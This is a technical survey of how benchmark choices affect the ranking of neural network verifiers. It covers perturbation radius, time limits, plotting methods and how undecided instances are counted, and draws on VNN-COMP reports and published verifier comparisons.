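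Random slowdowns most affect tools that finish many instances close to the time limit. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2026, the tool n2v needed 110 of the 116 seconds allowed, so it would probably have timed out on a machine running 10% slower. α,β-CROWN needed 1.5 seconds and would still have finished in time. The competition report gives only one result per tool and instance, so readers can't tell from it how large the effect is.

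Measurements for verifiers are scarce. Le and Cao cite the 2025 VNN-COMP report, which found that rounding can make the same verification give different results on different hardware.

Research on faster text generation with language models offers a good way to measure variation between runs. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) describes five runs with the same seed and five with different seeds. The same-seed runs differ only because of the machine, for example through GPU scheduling, and their measured speedup had a standard deviation below 0.009. The speedup varied more across the runs with different seeds. Repeating a verifier comparison this way would be practical if researchers reran only the instances that finished near the time limit or depended on a random search.

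### How often papers report uncertainty

There seems to be no count of how often papers that compare verifiers report confidence intervals or statistical tests. The closest is Le and Cao's survey of 11 papers from 2019 to 2026 on making networks more certifiably robust, none of which gave a confidence interval. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, well below the 28.9-point spread among Le and Cao's own MNIST networks. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. That may be too harsh, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for certified robustness may vary less from seed to seed.

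Confidence intervals and significance tests were also rare in machine learning as a whole. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) reports a text search of the 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017, a leading conference. Only 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval", and another 11 contained a term from significance testing.

Some papers now include a checklist that asks about statistical significance. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026), which presents a new verification method, answers "No" to the question of whether it reports error bars or other information about statistical significance.

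## How does the choice of perturbation radius change the ranking?

A robustness comparison needs a perturbation radius as well as a set of images. The same hundred images can be an easy benchmark at one radius and a nearly impossible one at another. Performance also drops at different radii for different verifiers, so the choice of radius can change their ranking.

### Why middle radii are the hardest

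If a network is robust at one radius around an image, it is also robust at every smaller radius, because the larger box of allowed inputs contains the smaller one. Each correctly classified image therefore has a critical radius, ε\*, below which the right answer is unsat and above which it is sat.

Few neurons are unstable at radii far below ε\*, so the bounds are tight and a verifier can often prove the property without splitting. At radii far above ε\*, counterexamples fill so much of the box that a simple attack finds one quickly. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) gives the same reasons why very small and very large radii are easy, and places the hardest radii where many neurons are unstable. Close to ε\*, the margin between the correct label and its nearest rival can shrink almost to zero, so even slightly loose bounds wrongly indicate a possible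 violation. Any counterexamples at these radii are rare.

In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the radius at which the result switches from unsat to sat, using three small MNIST networks and ten images. They tried 20 radii up to about 0.4, then approached the switch from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a run exceeded one hour. Of 798 runs, 474 timed out, many of them near the switch. That share means little, because the search continued until a run timed out. But their solver, a general-purpose optimiser with no built-in attack, also timed out on most of the instances they expected to be sat, which suggests that large radii are easy only for verifiers that include a good attack.

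When ε is very close to the critical radius ε\*, verifiers can give wrong answers as well as time out. Troxell and colleagues computed ε\* exactly for some of their generated instances and set ε to 0.999 times that value. Several verifiers then reported counterexamples although none existed, which the researchers attributed mainly to numerical tolerances.

The range of radii that are hard to solve differs between verifiers. Suppose that on a typical image, verifier P proves robustness up to 0.010 and finds counterexamples from 0.025, while Q proves robustness up to 0.015 but finds counterexamples only from 0.040. Both solve the instance at 0.005 and 0.050, but only Q solves it at 0.012 and only P solves it at 0.030. A paper that reports only one or two radii can therefore, intentionally or not, use those where its own method does best.

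### The same verifiers at nine radii

König and colleagues ran their eight verifiers at nine radii: their main radius of 0.012, four smaller ones (0.004, 0.005, 0.008 and 0.01) and four larger ones (0.02, 0.025, 0.03 and 0.04). The table compares the results at 0.012 with the totals over all nine radii, for the MNIST networks with ReLU. It gives each tool's marginal contribution as a number of instances, with the tool's share in brackets. These figures were calculated separately for CPU and GPU tools.

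| Verifier | Solved at 0.012 (of 2,500) | Solved at all nine (of 22,500) | Marginal contribution at 0.012 | Marginal contribution at all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 15,800 | 16 (0.16) | 411 (0.23) |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 15,144 | 18 (0.17) | 288 (0.16) |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 9,457 | 20 (0.19) | 784 (0.44) |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 8,206 | 26 (0.25) | 212 (0.12) |
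| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 3,716 | 23 (0.22) | 103 (0.06) |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 18,955 | 0 (0.00) | 6 (0.02) |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 17,799 | 18 (0.69) | 110 (0.27) |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 9,886 | 8 (0.31) | 287 (0.71) |

Ranking the tools by solved count gives the same order at radius 0.012 as over all nine radii, for both groups. One reason is that the solved count depends heavily on which networks a tool can process, and the radius doesn't change that. At 0.012, BaDNB returned errors on 1,312 instances and solved the other 1,188. If the same errors occur at every radius, BaDNB can't solve more than 1,188 instances at any of them, while β-CROWN solved 2,106 on average.

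Marginal contribution is much less stable. MN-BaB leads BaDNB by 0.69 to 0.31 at radius 0.012 but trails by 0.27 to 0.71 over all nine radii. Someone who already has β-CROWN and wants a second tool would pick MN-BaB on the first result and BaDNB on the second. But the first result is based on only 26 instances, 18 for MN-BaB and 8 for BaDNB. If each instance were equally likely to go to either tool, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, and more often if instances from the same network tend to go to the same tool. The reversal may be due as much to this small count as to the radius.

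The effect of the radius is clearer in Marabou's results. At small radii, most of the other CPU tools solve far more instances than Marabou, but at large radii it is competitive or better. Its total doesn't show this difference, and also depends on which radii are included. Five of the nine are 0.012 or smaller, and a set with more large radii would have helped Marabou.

Marabou was the only CPU tool that solved 784 of the instances, so its answers on them can't be checked against another CPU tool's. Over all nine radii, 9,290 of Marabou's 9,457 answers count as unsat. König (2025) explains in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that some of the verifiers don't return counterexamples by default and that the study treated those instances as unsat.

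On CIFAR-10, changing the radius hardly affects the ranking. The order by solved count again stays the same in both groups, Neurify's share of the marginal contributions moves only from 0.75 to 0.71, and the three GPU tools keep the shares they had at 0.012. This is probably because most of the solved instances were already sat at 0.012 (2,262 of the 2,364 that the GPU tools solved), and a counterexample at 0.012 is still a counterexample at every larger radius. For most of these networks, 0.012 was already above the range of radii where verification is hard.

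On MNIST, 2,180 of the 2,308 instances that the GPU tools solved were unsat, so for most images the radius was still below the range where verification is hard. When König and colleagues raised the radius from 0.012 to 0.2 for nnenum and VeriNet, the number of undecided runs rose from 1,447 to 2,971 out of 5,000.

### Conventional radii and training radii

Many papers take their radius from earlier work. For CIFAR-10, common values are 2/255 and 8/255, or about 0.008 and 0.031. König and colleagues chose 0.012 as their main radius because it is larger than 1/255, the smallest value in the literature, and close to other common choices.

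A shared radius makes papers comparable, but its distance from ε\* varies by image. The OVAL team, which proposed a benchmark described in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), objected that using one radius for all images can produce properties that are either easy for every method or too hard for all of them. The ranking then depends on the few images in between, and a solved count doesn't show how few there are.

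Another option is to verify a network at the radius used to train it. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) does this for a CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness at 8/255. It takes the first 100 test images and drops the misclassified ones, which leaves 56 properties.

The training radius is a natural choice because the network is meant to be robust there, but results may not carry over to other radii or to networks trained in the ordinary way. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks whose weights take only two values. One small CIFAR-10 network trained at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 26.13%, 8.26% and 2.39% at three increasing radii. Verification took longer at larger radii, but at any given radius it was faster for networks trained at a larger one. Testing each network only at its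 own training radius therefore mixes the effect of the radius with the effect of training.

### A separate radius for each image

Researchers can avoid instances that are too easy or too hard by choosing a radius for each image. Lu and Kumar found each radius by binary search with an existing verifier, BaBSR. They kept only properties that BaBSR proved or timed out on, and sorted them by how long BaBSR took. They compared BaBSR with MIPplanet, which relies on a commercial optimiser, and with their own method, which uses a graph neural network to choose which neuron to split.

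| Group | BaBSR's time on each property (s) | Properties | BaBSR mean (s) | MIPplanet mean (s) | GNN mean (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | under 800 | 467 | 545 | 1,499 | 273 |
| Medium | 800 to 2,400 | 773 | 1,370 | 2,241 | 592 |
| Hard | over 2,400 | 426 | 3,128 | 2,251 | 1,577 |

Lu and Kumar warn that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium groups aren't comparable with those of the other methods, because those groups include only properties that BaBSR solved. They consider all the other numbers fair, which seems too generous because the selection also affects the mean times. MIPplanet's mean time barely changes between the medium and hard groups, but it is slower than BaBSR on the easy and medium groups and faster on the hard one, because "hard" here means hard for BaBSR. The GNN's advantage is more convincing, because it takes half of BaBSR's time even on the easy group,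 where the selection favours BaBSR.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still uses a similar search to set a radius between 0 and 16/255 for each image. At each step, the researchers run a baseline verifier and count the subproblems it creates. If they choose radii at which the baseline needs many subproblems, any new method they compare with it starts with an advantage.

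The OVAL21 benchmark in VNN-COMP reduces this problem by not using a complete verifier to set the radius. It has three CIFAR-10 networks with ten random, correctly classified images each. One binary search finds the largest radius at which a standard attack fails, and another finds the smallest radius at which a fairly simple bound calculation fails to prove robustness. With $\varepsilon_{lb}$ as the smaller of the two results and $\varepsilon_{ub}$ as the larger, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) gives the final radius as

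$$\varepsilon = \tfrac13\,\varepsilon_{lb} + \tfrac23\,\varepsilon_{ub}.$$

If the bounds cannot prove robustness at radii of 2/255 or more, and the attack finds no counterexample at radii up to 8/255, the radius is set to 6/255. To solve the instance, a verifier then needs tighter bounds or a better attack than the ones used to set the radius.

The benchmark separates the tools. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on a CPU server with a 360-second limit, and the verifiers solved between 3 and 20 of the 30 instances. As with filtered images, though, these shares don't measure certified accuracy, and they overstate the differences between the tools.

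### Largest certified radii and full curves

Some papers report the largest radius at which a verifier can prove robustness, instead of comparing verifiers at a fixed radius. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis*, report certified radii up to 3.31 times as large as those of related work. This figure is the best case and doesn't show the typical improvement. A ratio also leaves out the radii themselves, and an increase from 0.001 to 0.0033 doesn't help someone who needs 0.01. The guarantees in this comparison differ too, because the new method's hold with high probability (at least 99%) and are not strict proofs.

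An average over images is more informative than a maximum, but it can still hide differences. Let $r_i$ be the largest radius that a verifier proves for image $i$, with $r_i = 0$ if the network misclassifies the image, and let $C(\varepsilon)$ be the certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$. A proof at one radius covers all smaller ones, so for $N$ images

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = \int_0^\infty C(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

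The mean certified radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Suppose one verifier proves every image robust up to a radius of 0.02, while another proves half of them robust up to 0.04 and the rest not at all. Both have a mean of 0.02, but the full curve shows that the first verifier is ahead at a radius of 0.01, with a certified accuracy of 100% against 50%, and the second is ahead at 0.03, with 50% against 0%.

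In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that two networks with the same certified accuracy at a preset radius can differ greatly in how much larger a perturbation they would tolerate. They therefore estimated ε\* for each image with a binary search over radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, running several queries at once. With two queries at a time, each image took about 12 queries and three and a half CPU hours on average. For 12 small MNIST networks, timeouts and other failures loosened the estimate in only 61 of 2,301 cases. For the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable curves.

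Papers more often report a few points on the curve. *FocusBranch* (2026) considers a different kind of perturbation, in which an attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. It reports verifying 99.8% of the candidate instances at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. The overall figure of 87.8%, which also includes six pixels, depends on how many instances the researchers ran at each setting.

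Testing at several radii can also reveal a weakness. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) compares training methods this way and finds that its proposed method generally shortens verification. The exception is one model at a radius of 0.3, which results at smaller radii alone would not have shown.

Curves are easiest to read when only the radius changes. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) studies properties that compare a network's outputs on two nearby inputs, and tests nine settings from easy to hard. For its larger image tasks, the time limit rises from 1,800 to 3,600 and then 7,200 seconds as the allowed distance between the two inputs grows. The longer limits let the verifiers solve more of the hard instances, so their performance appears to decline more slowly with distance than it would under a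 fixed limit.

### Do researchers pick favourable radii?

There seems to be no documented case of researchers running a verifier at several radii and publishing only the ones that favoured it, and no survey of how often this happens. The closest evidence is a general complaint by König and colleagues that researchers typically evaluate a method on a small number of benchmarks, often created solely to evaluate it, and that several methods are claimed to be the state of the art without a direct comparison. This gives grounds for suspicion, but it isn't specifically about radii, and they don't count cases.

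There can also be innocent reasons for testing only a few radii. *FocusBranch* tests two of its networks only at a radius of three pixels. It explains that the bounds for these networks are too loose at larger radii and that earlier papers made the same choice. Computing time is another common reason, because each extra radius requires repeating the whole run.

Readers can check whether a paper uses the same radii as the work it compares against. If it introduces a new radius without giving a reason, and the code is public, they can rerun the verifiers at a slightly smaller and a slightly larger radius. If the leading verifier loses its lead at both, the lead depends on the chosen radius, though that wouldn't show that anyone chose the radius to produce it.

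## How does the time limit change the ranking?

Every comparison stops each run after a fixed time, because a complete verifier could otherwise work on one hard instance for years. König and colleagues allow 3,600 seconds per instance, while the limits in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 average 141 seconds. A longer limit can change which verifier wins, because one that starts slowly may catch up later.

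### How to draw and read a cactus plot

A cactus plot shows how many instances each verifier solved within any time limit up to the one the researchers used. Each verifier has its own curve, which plots its running times on the instances it solved, from shortest to longest. The shortest time is the curve's height above 1 on the horizontal axis, the second shortest is its height above 2, and so on. The time axis is usually logarithmic because a few hard instances take far longer than the rest. A curve that reaches further right means the verifier solved more instances, and a lower curve means shorter times.

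Under a limit of 30 seconds, the winner is the verifier whose curve has reached the most instances below a horizontal line at 30 seconds. If two curves cross at 50 seconds, both verifiers have solved the same number of instances by then. One leads under limits just below 50 seconds and the other under limits just above, so the ranking depends on which limit is chosen.

Suppose verifier A solves 70 of 100 instances in 5 seconds each and never solves the rest, while verifier B solves 85 in 40 seconds each. A wins 70 to 0 if the limit is 30 seconds per instance, but B wins 85 to 70 if the limit is 60 seconds.

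Some comparisons combine solved count and speed in one number, PAR-2, short for penalised average running time with a factor of two. With $N$ instances, a time limit $T$, and $u$ instances left unsolved, it is

$$\text{PAR-2} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{i \text{ solved}} t_i + 2T\,u\Bigr),$$

where $t_i$ is the running time on instance $i$ and lower is better. It can disagree with the solved count:

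| Limit (s) | Solved by A | Solved by B | PAR-2 of A (s) | PAR-2 of B (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 21.5 | 60 |
| 60 | 70 | 85 | 39.5 | 52 |
| 3,600 | 70 | 85 | 2,163.5 | 1,114 |

With a 60-second limit, B solves more instances but A has the better PAR-2. Their PAR-2 scores are equal at a limit of about 102 seconds, and above that B leads on both measures. Each verifier behaves the same at 3,600 seconds as at 60, but the penalty for an unsolved instance rises from 120 to 7,200 seconds, so A's 15 extra failures outweigh its speed.

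With the 60-second limit, A needs 2,150 seconds of computing time for the whole set and B needs 4,300. Someone who rechecks a network after every change might prefer A, but B is the better choice for getting as many proofs as possible before a release.

### What a cactus plot leaves out

A cactus plot doesn't show which instances a verifier solved, or which results were proofs and which were counterexamples. Two verifiers that each solve 50 of 100 instances can have identical curves even if they solved none of the same instances.

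The plot also sorts each verifier's times separately, so the tenth points on two curves usually belong to different instances. Suppose verifier A solves three instances in 1, 10 and 100 seconds, and verifier B solves the same instances in 100, 1 and 10 seconds. Their curves are identical, although A is a hundred times as fast on the first instance and B is ten times as fast on the other two.

A cumulative distribution contains the same information with the axes swapped, and it leaves out the same things. It plots the share of instances solved against time, so the time limit becomes a vertical line and benchmarks of different sizes are easier to compare. In König and colleagues' plot for MNIST, Neurify's curve ends far below VeriNet's, but they note that Neurify tended to be faster on the instances it could solve. Most of its failures came from an image format that it can't read, so a longer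 time limit would not fix them.

A scatter plot compares verifiers on each instance, but only two at a time. Each point is an instance, and its coordinates are the two verifiers' times. Points on the diagonal are ties. Instances that only one verifier solved lie along an edge, at the time limit.

König and colleagues' scatter plots show that VeriNet and nnenum, the two best CPU verifiers on MNIST, each solve instances that the other misses. They therefore tried splitting the hour between them. With 1,800 seconds each, the two together solve 1,817 instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet and 1,754 for nnenum with the full 3,600 seconds. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solve 963 this way, compared with 915 for Neurify and 841 for VeriNet alone. In both pairs, giving the second half hour to the other verifier solved more instances than letting either one continue, which a cactus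 plot could not have shown.

Using any of these plots to estimate results under a shorter time limit assumes that the verifier would have run the same way under that limit. In VNN-COMP, each tool's script receives the time limit along with the network and the property. A tool can use the limit to set, for example, how long it searches for counterexamples before it starts branching. It might therefore solve more instances under a 20-second limit than its curve shows at 20 seconds.

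### Running times that nobody observed

When a run stops at the time limit, we know only that the instance needs more time than that. Statisticians call such a value *censored*. B's 15 unsolved instances might each need 61 seconds or far longer, so B's true mean running time is unknown.

Leaving unsolved instances out of the mean is worse, because improving a verifier can then raise its mean time. A's mean over the instances it solved is 5 seconds. If a new version is just as fast on those instances and also solves a hard one in 3,000 seconds, the mean rises to 47 seconds.

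Some quantities don't depend on the censored times. We know exactly what share of instances a verifier solves within any time up to the limit. If it solves more than half of them, we also know its median time over all instances. A's median is 5 seconds whether the limit is 10 seconds or an hour.

Memory limits also censor running times. nnenum often ran out of memory on MNIST, but when König and colleagues gave it more memory, it solved few additional instances and instead timed out about as often as it had run out of memory. Its memory errors came mostly from hard instances that failed early, so treating them as unsolved at the time limit is reasonable here.

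### A real crossing

In König and colleagues' comparison of GPU verifiers on the MNIST networks with ReLU, MN-BaB solves more instances than β-CROWN at short time limits, but β-CROWN has solved the most by 3,600 seconds. On CIFAR-10, MN-BaB also solves many instances sooner than the others, but BaDNB solves the most by the end.

König and colleagues also give solved counts for a GPU time limit of about 77 seconds. They divided the original limit by 46.9 to bring the cost of GPU runs down to that of CPU runs.

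| Verifier | MNIST, 77 s | MNIST, 3,600 s | CIFAR-10, 77 s | CIFAR-10, 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,245 | 2,247 | 1,819 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,083 | 2,103 | 1,622 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,171 | 1,188 | 2,217 | 2,332 |

The verifiers rank in the same order at every limit from 77 seconds to an hour, because solved counts can't fall as the limit rises and each verifier solved more instances in 77 seconds than the one ranked below it solved in an hour. A limit longer than an hour wouldn't have put MN-BaB ahead on MNIST. It stopped with an error on 301 instances and ran out of time or memory on 96. Even if it had solved all 96, its count would have reached only 2,199.

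The mean times imply that the curves for β-CROWN and MN-BaB cross before 22 seconds. β-CROWN's mean is 96 seconds over the 2,308 instances that at least one of the three verifiers solved. It failed on 61 of these, and each failure counts as 3,600 seconds, which leaves at most about 3,100 seconds for the 2,247 it solved. MN-BaB never solves more than 2,103, so at any time limit where it is level or ahead, at least 144 of the instances β-CROWN solves must take longer than that limit. With a limit of 22 seconds or more, those 144 would take more than 3,100 seconds in total.

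At such short times, the ranking may depend on when the clock starts. On the CIFAR-10 networks with max-pooling layers, MN-BaB's mean time is 0.008 seconds, which is too short to include starting the program and loading a network. If β-CROWN's times include some of this startup time, that alone could explain MN-BaB's early lead.

For these three verifiers, the time limit matters below 22 seconds but hardly at all above 77. The CPU verifiers may be more sensitive to it because they time out far more often. VeriNet, for example, timed out on 697 MNIST instances. König and colleagues don't report how many instances each CPU verifier solved at a shorter limit.

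### How VNN-COMP sets its limits

In VNN-COMP, the people who propose a benchmark also choose its time limits, which can differ between instances. Under the rules, the limits of all instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours. A proposer can, for example, include six instances with an hour each or 100 instances with 3.6 minutes each. More instances make the solved count less dependent on chance, but leave less time for each one.

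Ladner and colleagues list the total time for each benchmark in 2026, from which the average limit follows:

| Benchmark | Instances | Total (hours) | Average limit (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 6.0 | 20 |
| CORA | 180 | 1.5 | 30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 5.6 | 100 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 6.0 | 116 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 6.0 | 360 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 6.0 | 480 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 11.5 | 600 |
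| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15.0 | 900 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 6.0 | 1,200 |

Several of these limits come from the time budget, not from how long a user would wait. The proposers of the ACAS Xu and traffic-sign benchmarks state that they chose 116 and 480 seconds, respectively, to fit into six hours. The proposer of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark selected instances by α,β-CROWN's running time, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The competition allows only 360 seconds per instance on average, so a tool can time out on instances that α,β-CROWN solved during the selection.

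The team behind the tool CORA limited the CORA benchmark to 30 seconds per instance to encourage fast verification, but its own tool solved 140 of the 180 instances, fewer than seven other tools. The leaders solved 152, and SuperSimple, which never branches, solved 147. At this limit, the benchmark therefore mainly tests a verifier's quick first steps, although the remaining instances might be too hard even with more time.

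Two benchmarks exceed the six-hour budget: LinearizeNN, on a controller for taxiing aircraft, and ml4acopf, on power grids. Neither the rules nor the benchmark descriptions explain why. The proposers of ml4acopf may have counted properties instead of instances, since its 23 properties at 600 seconds each would take only 3.8 hours. That can't be the reason for LinearizeNN, because each of its 60 instances has its own property. To fit within six hours, the limits could average at most 360 seconds per instance for LinearizeNN and 313 for ml4acopf. The organisers publish the result files, so anyone can check whether these lower limits would change the scores.

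### Start-up time

Before a verifier can start on an instance, it has to load its libraries and often prepare a GPU. VNN-COMP measures this overhead by running each tool on trivial networks and taking the shortest time. In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, with 1.7 for Vibecheck, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 7.5 for PyRAT.

The organisers use the overhead to adjust each tool's time limit. ACT's overhead of 10.9 seconds would hardly matter under a one-hour limit. On safeNLP, where the limit is 20 seconds, ACT would have only 9.1 seconds for verification without the adjustment, while nnenum would have 19.1. safeNLP has almost a third of the instances in the regular track, so it strongly affects the total solved counts. However, the adjustment changes a result only if the tool finishes during the extra seconds, and many safeNLP runs probably end well before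 that because the networks are small.

Until 2023, start-up time could also affect the scores through a bonus for speed. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition without the bonus.

The correction is only approximate because the time to load a large network still counts against the limit. A trivial network loads almost instantly, but VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters. Whether start-up time should count depends on how the verifier is used. Someone who checks a single property has to wait for it, while someone who checks 10,000 images in one session may wait for it only once. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

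### Stopping hopeless runs early

Long limits use a lot of computing time mainly because of the runs that fail. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 600 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark proposed by the Marabou team, α,β-CROWN solved 193 of 500 instances and used 51.7 GPU hours. The 307 unsolved instances took about 51.2 of those hours, and the 193 solved ones took about half an hour in total.

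Their method tries to recognise such failures while the verifier is still running. Every 10 seconds, a classifier predicts whether the verifier will solve the instance before the limit. It uses facts fixed from the start, such as the number of unstable neurons and the first bounds, and facts that change during the run, such as the number of open branches and the current bounds. If the classifier is more than 99% confident that the run will time out, the method stops the run and records the answer as unknown.

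Kaulen and his co-authors tested this on three verifiers and 11 benchmarks, though not every verifier could run on every benchmark. On average, the method cut running time by 64%. Among the instances still running after 10 seconds, it correctly stopped 84% of the runs that would have timed out and wrongly stopped 5% of those that would have succeeded. Most successful runs end within 10 seconds, so few solved instances were lost overall. For α,β-CROWN, the total time fell from 326 to 71 GPU hours, and the number of solved instances fell by 17 out of 5,785.

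Ten of those 17 losses come from one MNIST network on which α,β-CROWN had solved 979 of 980 instances, so the classifier had only one timeout to learn from and little basis for recognizing others. Savings also vary, from 95% for α,β-CROWN on two benchmarks to none for Oval, another of the three verifiers, on the network with the ten losses.

Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on recorded runs and trained a separate set of classifiers for each verifier and benchmark. To use the method, one must first run the verifier to the full time limit on a training set, and the 64% doesn't account for that time. The method therefore saves time overall when there are many more instances of the same kind to verify, such as the rest of a 10,000-image test set after training on the first thousand.

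Early stopping also seems safe for ranking verifiers whose results clearly differ, since it left the order by solved count unchanged on every benchmark in the study. It is riskier when results are close. With early stopping, VeriNet solved eight fewer instances on one benchmark in the study, while α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck on CIFAR-100 in 2026 was only two instances.

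## How are undecided instances counted?

Certified accuracy counts an image as not robust when the verifier times out without finding a counterexample. It is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that are robust, and a better verifier or a longer time limit can raise it.

### Lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy

Take $N$ test images. Suppose a verifier proves $P$ of them robust and leaves $U$ undecided. On the other $F$ images the network fails, either because it mislabels the unchanged image or because the verifier found a counterexample. If these answers are correct, the true robust accuracy $R$ lies in the range

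$$\frac{P}{N} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{P+U}{N} = 1 - \frac{F}{N}.$$

When a verifier leaves some images undecided, the network's robust accuracy lies within a range. The lower end is the certified accuracy, and the upper end counts every undecided image as robust. More time or a second sound verifier can only narrow the range, because each newly decided image either raises the lower end or reduces the upper end.

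Two early papers report both a lower and an upper bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) bounds the adversarial error, the share of images that are not robust, so counterexamples give the lower bound and proofs give the upper bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports an upper bound on the error next to the error rate under a PGD attack. The paper prints a dash where verification proved nothing within the time limit. For those networks, the robust accuracy could be anything from zero to the accuracy under attack.

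### Six networks and 60,000 queries

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026 shows how wide the range can be. Its six image classifiers come from certified training, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. The proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, chose the instances from a run of α,β-CROWN in which 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out at 1,000 seconds. The table uses the figures that Ladner and colleagues list, and its last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

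| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | narrower | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | narrower | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | narrower | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
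| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the narrower CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wider network's. But its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, depending on how many undecided images are robust, and that range lies inside the wider network's range, so we don't know which network is more robust. If the same share of undecided images is robust for both networks, the wider one is more robust when that share exceeds 74%.

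The order depends on what we assume about the undecided images:

| Undecided images | Narrower | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not robust | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Left out | 70.69% | 70.36% |
| Robust as often as the decided images that the network labels correctly | 71.69% | 72.44% |
| Count as robust | 72.62% | 74.61% |

Leaving out the undecided images almost removes the gap, but this assumes that they are robust as often as the decided ones. The decided images include those the network mislabels, which a verifier can settle at once, so a fairer comparison uses only images the network labels correctly. For either network, about 85% of the decided images in this group are robust. If the undecided ones were robust at the same rate, the wider network would be robust on more images. This is still a guess, because undecided images are unusually hard, and many probably have a critical radius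 just above or below 2/255.

The ranges also overlap for the other two pairs, but the order of the networks is less doubtful there. If the same share of undecided images is robust for both networks in a pair, the narrower network stays ahead at 8/255 and the wider one stays ahead on TinyImageNet, whatever that share is.

Whether to rank by the lower bound depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who can act only on images with a proof should prefer the narrower network at 2/255, since an undecided image is as useless to them as a vulnerable one. Kaulen argues similarly in the benchmark's description that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. But calling the narrower network *more robust* is a different claim, which the timeouts leave open.

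A longer time limit may not help much. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare training methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network is better on either standard or certified accuracy and at least as good on the other. When they cut α,β-CROWN's limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the final fronts stayed the same. For two of the methods at 2/255, verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours and from 1,585 to 227 hours. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

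They conclude that much shorter time limits are enough to distinguish training methods. That is good evidence about rankings by certified accuracy, but it can't show which of the two networks ranks higher at 2/255, because the verifier had already run for the full 1,000 seconds on each of their undecided images.

Certified accuracies from different papers are harder to compare because earlier work on certified training used other verifiers (Oval or MN-BaB). If a new training method beats a published result by one or two percentage points, part of the gain could come from a verifier that leaves fewer images undecided.

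### Why an instance stays undecided

A solved count treats all undecided instances alike, whether the verifier ran out of time, ran out of memory or couldn't read the network. The difference matters to users because more time or memory may help with the first two, but not with a network that the verifier doesn't support.

König and colleagues counted how often each cause occurred, and the table gives their results for the 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks. "Other errors" are mostly unsupported network structures and failures for which the verifier reports no cause. The last column excludes these errors and gives the share of the remaining instances that each verifier solved.

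| Verifier | Solved | Out of time or memory | Other errors | Solved, leaving out other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 701 | 0 | 72% |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 746 | 0 | 70% |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 1,499 | 0 | 40% |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 629 | 1,000 | 58% |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 1,957 | 185 | 15% |
| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 2 | 251 | 99.9% |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 96 | 301 | 96% |
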